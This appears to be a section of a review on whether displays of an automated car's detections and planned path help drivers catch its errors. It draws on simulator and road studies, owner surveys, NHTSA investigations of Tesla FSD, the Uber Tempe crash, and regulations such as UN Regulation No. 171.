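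Participants were also far better prepared than most drivers would be. They had practised with their display, including one silent failure, and then experienced six more on a single drive. While the car drove correctly, the boxes accurately marked what it had detected, so a missing box was a reliable warning. A real display that sometimes omitted objects the car had detected would give many false alarms. The researchers counted interventions outside these failures as errors, but their main results do not compare how many each display caused.

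The article is inconsistent about driving at night. In its results, people rated their awareness 0.25 points lower at night than by day, but its discussion section reports a higher rating and describes a "night-time vigilance effect". Sensors on participants' arms and legs showed that their muscles were more likely to tense before a takeover at night, which could be a sign of alertness. But any extra vigilance was not enough to make up for the dark, since the odds of taking over were about one-fifteenth of those by day and people acted 0.59 seconds later.

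### Failures that researchers have not tested

In these experiments, the display accurately showed the mistake the car was about to make. Spießl's displayed path came from the same faulty lane data that steered the car, so the car always followed it. Wang and colleagues also drew paths that matched what the car was about to do. In real vehicles, the display can fail to match what the car does, and few experiments have studied such mismatches.

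| Failure | What the driver would see | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The car misses a hazard | No box, or a path running into the hazard | Wang and colleagues |
| The car misjudges its lane | A path leaving the lane | Spießl |
| The car detects a hazard but does not plan for it | A box around the hazard and a path running into it | Mainly photographs |
| The car does not follow its displayed plan | A path that ends safely while the car drives on | No experiment found |

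Swain and colleagues used photographs, so their participants had no moving car to supervise. Wang and colleagues may have included some failures in which the car marked a hazard and drove at it anyway, since their combined display could show a wrong path even when no box was missing. But they did not report any such failures separately. It would be useful to know whether a box around a pedestrian makes drivers slower to brake when the path runs into that pedestrian.

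A car that leaves its displayed path would be harder to supervise, because the driver would have to trust the car's motion over the graphics. The airline pilots given faulty guidance in the 1980 runway experiment mostly trusted what they saw over the guidance, but only after the runway came into view and made the error obvious. A driver whose display shows the car stopping at a red light sees nothing that clearly contradicts it until the car should already be braking, and a driver who has relaxed may then have no time left to react.

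Researchers could test this by having drivers use an accurate display for several hours, then having it show that the car will stop safely when it will not. A comparison group would supervise the same failure without a display. If the drivers with the display braked later, the extra delay would measure the harm from misplaced trust in it.

### Could a usually correct path make drivers complacent?

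The planned path on the display will be right almost every time. After the car's owner has seen the path stop at the line for thousands of red lights, comparing it with each light will come to seem pointless, and the owner may start checking the path instead of the light. If the car then fails to detect a red light, nothing on the display will look unusual.

The rise in trust that Wang and colleagues found fits this account, as does a simulator experiment in which the car first issued a request to watch the road and then, if necessary, a request to take over. When the second request failed to come, drivers responded later, and some did not respond at all. Some delay was inevitable without a request, but the drivers who did nothing had apparently come to rely on the car to signal when they should act. A path display could encourage the same reliance even though it issues no requests.

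However, a driver without a display also has good reason to become complacent, so the fair comparison is between two experienced owners who have both relaxed. The owner whose display shows the car's planned path has a chance of seeing the mistake before the car's motion reveals it. This could matter a great deal, because Mole and colleagues predicted that a single second of delay would turn a small risk of leaving the lane into a likely outcome.

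Higher trust also does not necessarily lead to less checking. Trust did not remain in Wang and colleagues' final model of takeover success, so there is no sign that people who trusted the car more caught fewer failures. In Spießl's experiment, the path on the road helped people a great deal without clearly raising their trust. But both experiments lasted a single session, with failures every few minutes, so complacency had little chance to develop.

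Spießl's figures allow a rough estimate of how much complacency would cancel the path's benefit. At the first failure, 83% of people with the path on the road corrected the car in time, compared with 17% without a path. If people with the path catch no failures when they neglect to compare it with the lane, and people without one stay as alert as they were in the experiment, the benefit would disappear only if users made the comparison about one-fifth as often as the participants did. The path that Wang and colleagues tested had an estimated overall effect on takeovers of about zero, so any loss of attention could make it harmful.

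The case for displaying the car's planned path is therefore strongest when a failure makes the path look wrong, such as when it veers into the oncoming lane, because even a relaxed driver might notice that. Complacency is more dangerous when the wrong path looks normal, such as when the car fails to detect a red light or a pedestrian at the kerb.

Designers could make some of these failures easier to see. If the car's map includes traffic lights, the display could colour the path beyond each stop line as a warning until the car has recognised a green light. A missed red light would then look different from a green one on the display. This would not help if the car mistook red for green, and drivers would learn to ignore the colour if it often appeared at lights the car was handling correctly.

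## Road studies, surveys and interviews with drivers

Researchers have driven people through real traffic with experimental displays, recorded where the owners of partially automated cars look, and asked owners about their experiences. These studies capture glare, flicker and boredom that a simulator leaves out. They provide little direct evidence on whether a display helps drivers catch errors, because researchers can't let a car run a red light on a public road to see whether the driver stops it.

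### Boxes on a drive through the city

*Context-Based Prototyping of Human-Machine Interfaces for Autonomous Vehicles* (Flohr, 2023) describes a test of detection boxes in city traffic. A safety driver hidden behind a black curtain did all the driving in an electric Mercedes minivan, but the researchers told the 30 passengers, aged 20 to 70, that the car would drive itself and that the safety driver was on board only because the law required one. When the researchers revealed the deception at the end, 22 of the 30 said they had believed the car was driving itself.

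The passengers sat in the back and watched the road ahead on a 43-inch television, which stood in for a futuristic windshield. Each took three rides of about ten minutes, in an order that varied from person to person. On one ride, the only graphic was the message "System: OK". On another, the screen also showed counts of the pedestrians, cyclists, vehicles and traffic signs in view. On the third, it showed the counts and drew coloured boxes over the objects.

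| Average rating | "System: OK" only | Counts added | Counts and boxes added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understandable and predictable (1 to 5) | 3.1 | 3.3 | 4.0 |
| Useful (−2 to 2) | −0.4 | −0.1 | 0.5 |
| Trust (1 to 5) | 3.5 | 3.2 | 3.4 |
| Felt safe (1 to 5) | 3.9 | 4.1 | 4.2 |

People rated the car as clearly easier to understand and the display as more useful with the boxes. Their ratings of trust and perceived safety did not differ by a statistically significant amount. In their comments, however, 12 people said the boxes helped them build trust, and three said the boxes reduced it. From the comments alone, the researchers might have concluded that the boxes raise trust.

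Half the passengers liked the boxes best, but ten ranked them last, and in 16 of the 30 sessions people called them annoying, irritating or distracting. Some who preferred the plain screen argued that a person who isn't driving doesn't need to know what the car has detected, but a supervisor does need to know.

Kim, Yeo and colleagues (2023), in *What and When to Explain?*, got a more favourable result with mixed-reality graphics in real vehicles. They compared showing the car's perception, its attention, or both, either constantly or only in risky situations. Showing the car's perception raised passengers' ratings of trust, safety, usability and their own situation awareness without adding mental load. The two studies used different graphics and equipment, so it is hard to tell why trust rose in only one of them.

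Kim and colleagues also suggest using estimated traffic risk to decide when to show the graphics, especially when passengers are overwhelmed with information. This would reduce clutter for a supervisor too, but the graphics might never appear for a hazard the car has missed, as with boxes that appear only at a takeover request.

In their three-day study of personal displays, Colley and colleagues cite both road studies as confirming that showing detections and the planned path helps maintain appropriate trust. The minivan study only weakly supports this. Its passengers never saw a planned path, although 20 of them wanted one, and their average trust hardly changed. The study also could not have shown whether their trust was appropriate, because there was no automated driving to judge.

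### When graphics flicker or appear late

A small computer generated the boxes in the minivan from a webcam picture, and its mistakes were visible. In 12 sessions, passengers mentioned objects that the display marked late or not at all. Six people found the flickering and stuttering irritating. The object counts were also unsettling because they jumped so quickly in busy scenes. One passenger said the counts made people restless and tempted them to keep checking the display.

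Another passenger complained that the car had braked before the display recognised the traffic light, because the hidden driver had seen the light sooner than the webcam software did. The researchers had warned everyone that the boxes didn't come from the car's own sensors and might be inaccurate, but several people were still disturbed when the boxes didn't match the driving.

Tesla's Reality View could produce the same mismatch, because the model that draws it does not drive the car. Each time the car brakes for something not yet on the screen, the driver has more reason to ignore missing graphics.

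Two of the minivan passengers worked out for themselves that they could treat an unmarked object as one the car had not recognised. Only four of the 30 wanted the display to mark every object. Eleven wanted only objects that affected the ride, and 12 wanted only hazards. Marking fewer objects makes sense for a calmer journey, but a supervisor could not then tell whether the car had missed an unmarked object.

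Most passengers (23) wanted to choose what the display showed and when. One expected the boxes to become distracting with frequent use and expected to want to turn them off. Many owners of Level 2 cars could likewise switch off a display, even one that had helped people in a short test.

### Where drivers look with Autopilot on

Cameras in privately driven cars can record how people behave when no researcher is with them. *A model for naturalistic glance behavior around Tesla Autopilot disengagements* (2021), from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), analyses 290 non-emergency occasions when drivers on highways switched off Autopilot, Tesla's system for steering and speed control. The researchers compared where drivers looked just before and just after they took over.

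With Autopilot on, drivers looked away from the road for longer at a time. Their longest and most frequent glances were down or towards the centre of the dashboard, and 22% of these lasted more than two seconds. After drivers took over, the figure was 4%, according to the news site ScienceAlert. They also looked at the mirrors and side windows more often when driving manually.

A car at 100 km/h travels 56 metres in two seconds. The researchers found little difference in the length of glances at the road, so there was little sign that drivers partly made up for long glances away by then watching the road for longer.

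These figures come from the moments around a takeover, which may not be typical of the whole drive. Drivers who have just taken the wheel are probably more attentive than usual, which would exaggerate the difference, but drivers about to take over may already be watching the road more closely, which would make it look smaller. The study also did not test whether the long glances led to crashes or near-misses.

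*Visual attention and steering wheel control* followed 16 Tesla owners on free-flowing highways to test whether drivers pay less attention the longer Autopilot is on. Glances down and to the centre of the dashboard rose above 18% immediately after drivers switched it on, and hands-free driving rose by 32%.

A change this sudden is unlikely to be the slow loss of vigilance that Greenlee and colleagues measured over 40 minutes. Drivers seem to have decided they could now look elsewhere, although some early glances may have been checks that Autopilot was on. A display that keeps tired people alert would not address this problem, because these drivers had not had time to get tired.

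Both studies cover highways, and drivers may behave differently in cities. Morales-Alvarez, Smirnov and colleagues (2020), in *Vehicle Automation Field Test*, observed drivers of an automated vehicle in real traffic and found that road features determined how much visual attention the drivers paid and how much they trusted the automation. What the drivers did while the car drove also affected how quickly they took over.

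### Does the drawing pull drivers' eyes from the road?

The MIT recordings don't support the conclusion that Tesla's animated drawing of the traffic caused the long glances. The researchers classed these glances as unrelated to driving, a category that includes looks at music, messages, the navigation map and a phone in the driver's lap.

Tesla put the drawing behind the steering wheel in cars with an instrument panel, and on the centre screen in the Model 3. MIT began collecting its data in 2016, before the Model 3 went on sale, so at least some of the drivers would have seen the drawing behind the wheel and must have glanced at the centre screen for other reasons.

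Classing all these glances as unrelated to driving creates the opposite problem in a Model 3, because it counts some supervision as distraction. For example, a driver may look at the centre screen to check whether the car has detected a lorry. To tell supervision from distraction, researchers would need to know what was on the screen and which part of it the driver was looking at.

A fairer test would compare drivers of the same car model with and without the drawing. Tesla could use a software update to hide the drawing from a random group of volunteers for a few weeks. If drivers who still had the drawing looked at the centre screen more often or for longer, the drawing would be responsible. The company could also compare how early each group stepped in when the car made a mistake.

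### How often a driver would have to check

Elon Musk said in the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Elon Musk* that the whole point of Tesla's on-screen drawing is to provide a "health check" on the car's perception of reality. This is a sensible use for an occasional glance, since an owner who sees lorries vanish from the screen every morning on the same bridge learns to be careful there.

Catching a single error as it happens requires far more looking. At 50 km/h, a display that shows the car has failed to detect a red light 100 metres ahead gives the driver 4.7 seconds to start responding. If the driver looks at the screen at regular intervals, regardless of what is ahead, and needs one second to read it, a look must begin in the first 3.7 seconds to be useful.

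| One-second look every | Share of time looking at the screen | Chance of seeing the error in time |
|---|---|---|
| 3.7 s | 27% | 100% |
| 5 s | 20% | 74% |
| 10 s | 10% | 37% |
| 30 s | 3% | 12% |

To be certain of catching the error, a driver would have to look at the screen for more than a quarter of the drive. Few people would keep this up, and it would be dangerous, because a child could run into the road while the driver was looking at the screen.

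Drivers can use the screen much better at traffic lights, because they can see a junction coming and look once as they approach. They can't time a glance this way for a pedestrian who steps out from behind a van. A centre-screen drawing is therefore better for checking hazards that drivers can anticipate, while watching the road is better for catching sudden ones. A head-up display would shorten each glance but bring back the risk of attentional tunnelling.

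### What owners report

*Investigating Driver Experience and Augmented Reality Head-Up Displays in Autonomous Vehicles* (Dikmen, 2017) reports a survey in which Tesla owners rated the Autopilot display 4.04 out of 5 for usefulness. The survey ran in April and May 2016, when the display was much simpler than it is now. Tesla's early visualizations showed only road markings and some vehicles, according to Not a Tesla App.

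Sixty-two percent of the Autopilot users had experienced at least one unexpected or unusual behaviour. Drivers described 91 such events. About three quarters involved lane detection. In these, cars swerved, or tried to take an exit or cross lanes, for no apparent reason, sometimes towards oncoming traffic. Another 16% involved speed, such as sudden braking.

Almost all the drivers took control after the event, and most switched Autopilot back on once the situation had passed. They generally did not consider the failures very risky, and owners trusted Autopilot more as they used it more. This is understandable, since each failure they caught ended well. They could also conclude from this that failures are easy to catch, although that is true only of the ones they noticed.

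The usefulness rating doesn't show whether the display helped with any of these events. An owner might value it for confirming that Autopilot is on, or that the car has detected the vehicle ahead, but still notice a swerve by feel. To find out, researchers would have to ask what the screen showed just before each failure and whether the driver had looked at it.

The 121 people who completed the survey were also far from typical drivers. Dikmen recruited them through online forums and social media, 94% were men, and more than half called themselves computer experts. They were very satisfied with their cars. They probably enjoy watching what the software is doing more than most drivers would, and anyone who had given up on Autopilot after a frightening failure may have been less likely to respond.

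Dikmen followed the survey with a laboratory experiment in which people watched driving videos with AR graphics that highlighted other vehicles. In some clips, a car moved into the lane ahead and the display failed to highlight it. People who could see what the car had detected adjusted their trust better, but the displays had no major safety-related benefit.

Interviews can explore these habits in more detail. In *(Mis-)use of standard Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta*, Nordhoff, Lee and colleagues report 103 in-depth interviews about how Autopilot and the test version of Full Self-Driving affected users' behaviour and perceptions. The test version extended Tesla's automation from highways to city streets. That is a large number of such interviews, but drivers can't recall every glance at a screen or describe a pedestrian whom both they and the car failed to notice.

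Combining interviews with eye tracking would partly solve this problem. A researcher could play back a recording soon after a drive and ask what the driver was checking during each look at the screen. The answers would help distinguish supervision from distraction, which neither the MIT recordings nor the owners' ratings can do.

### Screens for remote assistants

A remote assistant sees the street only on a screen, so looking at a detection display doesn't mean looking away from the road. Brandt, Brandenburg and colleagues (2025) tested whether such displays help in *Visualizing Detection Algorithms of Highly Automated Vehicles*. They showed 114 people simulated video from a Level 4 car's front camera. In each of seven scenes, the car had stopped safely because it could not handle a situation, such as roadworks or an accident blocking the road.

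One of four groups saw plain video. The other three saw video with boxes around vehicles and pedestrians, with those objects filled in with colour, or with both. None of the graphics clearly improved people's understanding of the car, their situation awareness or their trust. Average understanding in every group was between 3.08 and 3.18 out of 5.

The groups did differ in complacency, which the researchers measured with a questionnaire. Scores ranged from 2.75 out of 5 with boxes to 3.14 with coloured objects, and the overall difference was just statistically significant (p = 0.042). But no two groups differed clearly in direct comparisons. The researchers ran ten such overall tests, so one result this weak could easily be due to chance.

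The graphics could not have helped much. They marked the objects perfectly, so people had no detection errors to find, and in most scenes the plain video already showed that the car had stopped because its way was blocked. A planned path might have been more useful, because it could have shown the route the car had considered around the obstacle and where that route failed.

The participants were local volunteers, acquaintances and people recruited through LinkedIn. None were working remote assistants, and they watched the scenes without having to resolve them. A trained assistant who must choose a route for a stopped car might use the graphics differently. The experiment is also a poor guide to test operators, who have to notice problems themselves while the car is moving.

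## Defect investigations, crash reports and rules

Official investigators can study cases where a car has run a red light, which researchers can't safely stage in traffic. NHTSA can order a carmaker to hand over logs, video and recordings of the screen, which could show whether a display revealed an error before a crash. So far, the public record consists mostly of allegations, redacted crash reports and the agency's questions.

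### Red lights and wrong lanes

On 7 October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation (PE25012) into traffic violations by Teslas using Full Self-Driving (FSD), covering an estimated 2,882,566 vehicles. It is a preliminary evaluation, the stage at which the agency decides whether a possible defect deserves closer study. NHTSA started with 58 reported incidents, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries but no deaths. Drivers' complaints made up 44 of the 58, and only three of those involved a crash, presumably because in the others the driver stepped in or nothing was in the way.

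The complaints about missed and wrongly displayed signals remain allegations. Crash reports are firmer evidence because they come from Tesla, under a standing order that requires carmakers to report certain crashes involving driver assistance. In six of them, a Tesla with FSD engaged entered a junction against a red light and collided with other vehicles, and four of these crashes injured people. NHTSA's summary of the reports does not explain why the cars ran the red lights or describe what was on the screen.

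At least some of the cars appear to have stopped completely and then driven on. A driver who has just felt the car stop for a light has good reason to think it has recognised the light. If the car then pulls away at 2 m/s², and the driver notices at once, takes 1.5 seconds to react and brakes at 7 m/s², the car stops after about 3 metres, probably before it reaches the crossing traffic. If the driver is looking elsewhere for the first two seconds, it stops after about 16 metres, well inside the junction. A display could help by showing the planned move before the car starts, but the driver would have to watch it while the wait still feels safe.

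Several incidents happened at one junction in Joppa, Maryland, and NHTSA, working with the state's police and transportation authority, found signs that the fault might be repeatable. The agency understands that Tesla has since dealt with it there. A carmaker could warn drivers about a fault tied to one place, but only after other cars have made the error there.

The second large group of reports concerns cars that entered or tried to enter lanes meant for oncoming traffic. NHTSA had 18 complaints, two crash reports and two media reports of this. In other reports, cars went straight from a turn-only lane or turned from a lane meant for going straight. Some of the cars seem to have changed lanes with little notice to the driver. A displayed path that crossed a double yellow line would look wrong to the driver if it appeared early enough. NHTSA's main concern is also timing, specifically whether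 FSD's unexpected actions "forestall the driver's supervision", that is, happen too suddenly for the driver to catch.

### What the car showed and what it planned

On 3 December 2025, NHTSA sent Tesla a long list of questions (*Information Request ID PE25012-01*, 2025). By then the agency had 62 complaints, 14 crash reports and four media reports. Many of these 80 reports are unverified, and more than one could concern the same event, though Electrek (2026) calls them 80 documented violations.

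NHTSA defines the alleged defect as FSD either responding to signals, signs or lane markings in a way that may break traffic law, or failing to give the driver accurate, conspicuous and timely indications of what it intends to do. The agency has not found that the defect exists.

For each confirmed or alleged crash, NHTSA asks for a timeline that starts 30 seconds before the first violation. A car at 50 km/h covers 417 metres in that time, so the timeline would include the whole approach to a junction.

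| What the timeline should record | What investigators could learn |
|---|---|
| How the system classified signals, signs and markings, and whether it was right | Whether the car missed or misread the light |
| What it indicated to the driver about them | Whether the screen omitted or misreported the light |
| The driving it planned | Whether it recognised the light but planned to go anyway |
| How it indicated that plan | Whether the driver had a chance to see the mistake coming |
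| Alerts, and its readings of the driver's attention and hands | Whether the car gave a warning, and whether the driver seemed ready |
| The driver's steering, braking and acceleration | When the driver responded |

With this information, investigators could work out which step between the traffic light and the driver had failed. NHTSA also asks directly about conflicts between what the system indicates and its planned actions, and whether drivers receive any alert about them.

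Even complete logs would leave some uncertainty, because the detections that FSD records may not match what its driving network acted on. Driver-monitoring data also can't show whether the driver understood the screen.

Another request requires Tesla to list every alert that FSD gives when it takes an action that may break a traffic law, and to state how soon each alert follows detection, how long it lasts and what it looks like. Tesla may have nothing to list for failures that trigger no alert.

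NHTSA also asks Tesla to judge, for each crash, whether an attentive driver could have intervened adequately. This is close to what a supervisor most needs to know, but Tesla has an interest in saying yes, because that shifts blame towards the driver. The agency could use the timestamps to check Tesla's judgement by comparing when the error became visible with when it was too late to brake.

### Tesla's answers so far

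The original deadline was 19 January 2026. According to Asianet Newsable, Tesla asked for more time, saying that keyword searches had returned many records unrelated to traffic violations and that it still had 8,313 to review by hand, at about 300 a day. Reuters' *Tesla gets 5-week extension in US probe of Full Self-Driving traffic violations* (2026) reports that the agency moved the deadline for key answers to 23 February. In early March, NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01* (2026) gave Tesla until 13 April to describe its tests and software changes. Those answers would cover only FSD (Supervised), not the earlier Beta version.

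The crash timelines had the latest deadline. On 20 March, NHTSA agreed that Tesla would send the "agreed upon data" by 27 March, written accounts of incidents without such data by 3 April, and the remaining material by 17 April. The phrase "agreed upon" suggests that the two sides had negotiated the timelines' contents, so the timelines may include less than NHTSA first requested.

No public version of the timelines appears to exist, nor any published conclusion from NHTSA. A Digital Trends chronology from October 2026 lists the investigation only as opened, with no upgrade, closure or recall. The most useful answers may never become public. In the separate investigation of poor visibility, NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) records that Tesla requested confidentiality for an entire response, which left nothing to publish.

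### Poor visibility and late warnings

NHTSA opened that second investigation as PE24031 in October 2024, after four crashes, and on 18 March 2026 upgraded it to an engineering analysis, EA26002, covering 3,203,754 Teslas. An upgrade means the agency has enough information to suggest a real and significant safety problem, according to Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation*. An upgrade does not establish a defect or require a recall.

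The alleged defect has also changed. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) described a failure to react appropriately to poor visibility. Its successor of the same title (2026) describes a failure to detect that the system's performance has degraded and to warn the driver. The investigation is now largely about the information a supervisor receives.

NHTSA has identified nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes it reviewed, FSD failed to detect common conditions that impaired its cameras, gave no alert until immediately before the crash, or both. NHTSA then learned of more crashes in similar conditions from Tesla's responses, and in each of those FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. These findings come from the agency's own review, so they are stronger evidence than the drivers' complaints about red lights, but the investigation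 is still open.

If a display uses the same detections as the driving software, a vehicle that the software stops detecting should disappear from the screen too. A driver who noticed this would be warned even without an alert. But glare or dust can also hide the vehicle from the driver, and then the empty lane on the screen matches the view through the windshield. NHTSA has not published what the screens showed in these crashes.

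In July 2026, NHTSA asked Tesla for simulated recreations of what the screen would have displayed just before and during each crash, and for drawings of the car's planned path with the relevant road users (*Information Request ID EA26002-01*, 2026). A recreation is weaker evidence than a recording. It could be weaker still for crashes with the new Reality View, because the pictures depend partly on random noise. Unless Tesla saves the noise, running the model again could produce a different scene.

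According to NHTSA, the circumstances of the nine crashes indicate that drivers may not have known that conditions had impaired FSD, or that they were responsible for avoiding the hazard. Tesla could have made this more likely in 2024, when it changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. NHTSA wants to know why, and whether anyone tested how this affected drivers' ability to recognise that they had to step in. Tesla may have had a good reason, since drivers learn to ignore an alarm that sounds too often, but drivers who aren't looking at the screen will miss a silent alert.

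The agency also asks how long each step takes, from the obstruction coming into view to the alert and then to the system switching off. As an invented example, suppose a dust cloud is visible for six seconds before a car enters it at 100 km/h. If the system takes three seconds to recognise the cloud and one more to issue an alert, the driver has two seconds left. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react then has half a second, or 14 metres, to slow down.

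NHTSA has requested figures on how often the software correctly detects poor visibility, misses it, or raises a false alarm. An engineer could use them to do the same calculation for a missing alert as for a missing box.

Tesla's own analysis suggested that an updated version of the detector might have affected three of the nine crashes. The company began developing the update in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash of November 2023. In March 2026 the agency still had no information on when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

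In the July letter, NHTSA also quotes 15 public statements and asks whether each implies more capability than the system has. In one, Elon Musk wrote that FSD "can operate in all conditions". An owner who believes this has less reason to take a yellow message about poor visibility seriously. The agency also asks what feedback the design gives to keep drivers engaged when the attention monitor is not issuing alerts. A detection or planned-path display is supposed to provide this kind of feedback.

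Tesla's answers were due on 12 August. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) postponed eight of them, including the crash details and the list of alerts, to 23 September. Tesla's explanation of the missing chime was still due in August, but it does not appear to be public.

### The Uber test operator's screen and phone

The crash of an Uber test vehicle in Tempe, Arizona, is the best-documented case of an operator who had to watch both a road and a screen. On the night of 18 March 2018, the automated Volvo hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, published a preliminary report that May and its final report in November 2019.

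Uber relied on the operator in the driver's seat to intervene if the system failed. According to the preliminary report, the operator also had to monitor diagnostic messages on a screen in the centre of the dashboard and tag events for later review. Uber had earlier put two people in each test car, and the second handled much of this work. Once it moved to the driver's seat, the operator had to look away from the road to do it properly.

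Video from inside the car showed the operator repeatedly looking down towards the centre console. The operator told investigators that this was to monitor the system, but the final report found that a television programme had been streaming on the operator's phone. The NTSB concluded that the operator probably failed to monitor the road because of visual distraction by the phone, so the crash should not be attributed to the car's screen. Among the contributing factors, the NTSB listed Uber's inadequate safety procedures, poor oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency.

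As with drivers' glances at Tesla's centre screen, investigators could not tell from the video alone whether the operator was supervising or distracted, so they needed the phone data. The screen duties are still evidence that the job was badly designed, but they are not evidence of how a detection display affects an operator who is using it.

The logs also show that the car first detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact but gave the operator an audible alert only 0.2 seconds before it. The car classified her variously as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, but never as a pedestrian. Each time the classification changed, it discarded her earlier movement when predicting her path. A display that showed the changing label or a path running through her could have given an attentive operator several more seconds. Looking at the road could have done the same, though she was crossing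 in the dark.

### What crash reports leave out

Later crash reports often contain much less. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes Tesla's reports on two fatal crashes in which cars had stopped in live motorway lanes. Tesla blacked out the account of events, the software version and the field for the system's permitted operating area. Both reports list driver assistance as verified to be engaged, but they do not show whether the system stopped the car, whether the driver braked, or what was on the screen.

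Reporting on a fatal crash in Buena Vista, New Jersey, has a similar gap. In *A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man*, Lambert (2026) reports that Tesla's data confirm that its driver assistance was engaged when a Model 3 ran a stop sign and killed an 82-year-old man. The headline does not specify whether the system was Full Self-Driving (FSD) or Autopilot. FSD is meant to stop at stop signs, while basic Autopilot only steers and controls speed. If FSD was engaged, the car failed at its task, but if it was Autopilot, the driver may have misunderstood what the system was meant to do.

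In November 2026, Hill and Parkinson (2026) reported three more deaths in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* and raised the same problem of redaction. Other cases rest on the driver's account. After a Tesla hit a police car on a closed motorway in Fairfield, California, that October, the driver reportedly told investigators they had been asleep with FSD engaged. Digital Trends notes that investigators had not confirmed that FSD was active. If the driver was asleep, no visual display could have helped.

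Even with complete crash reports, investigators could not tell how often cars make mistakes. Suppose one fleet misses 1,000 red lights and its drivers catch 99% of the errors, while another misses 100 and its drivers catch 90%. If every uncaught error leads to a crash, both fleets have ten crashes. The first has worse software and better supervision, perhaps because of a better display, but the crash reports look the same. To compare the fleets, investigators would also need the number of errors that drivers caught and the distance driven. NHTSA has asked Tesla for mileage with FSD on and off, which would supply part of that data.

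The count of crashes may also be too low. NHTSA believes limitations in Tesla's data and labelling could have led to under-reporting of crashes in poor visibility. Senator Markey's office argues that Tesla receives no automatic report if a crash is severe enough to destroy the car's communications equipment, so its figures may omit some of the worst cases. Complaints have the opposite bias in one respect, since drivers are more likely to write about an alarming failure than an uneventful one, and publicity can prompt more complaints.

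Investigators also have no comparison group of similar drivers without the display. In its earlier work on Autopilot, NHTSA reviewed 956 crashes and found a trend of avoidable crashes involving hazards that an attentive driver would have seen. This is strong evidence that many drivers were not watching. But all of the cars had the display, so investigators can't tell from these crashes whether it made drivers less attentive or whether more of them would have crashed without it.

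The same difficulty applies to alerts. In December 2023, Tesla recalled just over two million cars and, among other changes, made Autopilot's visual alerts more prominent. Four months later, NHTSA opened a review of the remedy after crashes in cars that already had it. Those crashes show that the remedy did not prevent every crash, but not whether it made crashes rarer.

### What the rules require

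American rules do not require a Level 2 car to show what it detects or plans to do, so NHTSA has to rely mainly on its power to act against defects after cars are on the road. Elsewhere, regulators set some requirements in advance.

| Rule or test | Cars covered | Information for the driver |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation No. 171 | Level 2, in countries that apply it | System state, manoeuvres and the need for the driver to act |
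| Euro NCAP assisted-driving grading | Level 2 cars that it chooses to test | Points for clear system status, driver monitoring and honest consumer information |
| China's GB 44721-2026 | Levels 3 and 4, from July 2027 | Requirements for interaction with the driver |
| China's proposed Level 2 standard | Level 2 | System state, and warnings when hands or eyes are off the task |

UN Regulation No. 171, in force since September 2024, is the rule most relevant to supervisors. The driver must be able to tell whether the system is active or on standby, what manoeuvre it is carrying out and when they need to act. The system must also monitor whether the driver is engaged and escalate its warnings if they are not. The regulation distinguishes between manoeuvres that the driver starts, those the driver confirms and those the system starts. Amendments in 2025 made system-started manoeuvres possible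 on motorways. Advance notice is more important for these because the driver does not have to approve them.

These duties help with an unwanted lane change, because the car has a manoeuvre to announce. They help much less when the car misses a red light, because it continues with its status correctly shown as "active" and has no manoeuvre to announce. The regulation does not require a display of what the car has detected, which would let the driver check whether it had recognised the light.

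The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved FSD (Supervised) under Regulation 171 in April 2026. Popa reports that RDW sealed its safety review at Tesla's request. The review could have shown how a regulator judges whether Tesla's screen keeps a driver adequately informed. According to Digital Trends, the approval is provisional and an EU-wide vote is expected in December 2026 at the earliest. Germany supports approval but had objected that the product's name was misleading, and Tesla has offered to call it "Tesla Assisted Driving" in Europe.

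Euro NCAP, a European organisation that tests cars for consumers, can't forbid a system, but its grading gives carmakers a reason to inform drivers better. Since 2020 it has scored how well a system assists and how well it keeps the driver engaged, and counted the lower of the two. Tesla's Model 3 scored 87 out of 100 for assistance that year but only 36 for engagement, so most of its advantage in assistance didn't count. Counting the lower score is sensible for supervised automation, because better assistance can make drivers complacent. Euro NCAP reorganised its main star rating in 2026 and gave driver monitoring more weight.

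China published its first mandatory standard for Level 3 and 4 cars on 30 July 2026. It covers how a car handles hazards and interacts with its driver, and calls for confirmatory tests by third parties, according to Digital Trends. It does not apply to Level 2 cars. The industry ministry proposed a separate mandatory standard for those in September 2025, which emphasises detecting drivers who take their hands off the wheel or their eyes off the road.
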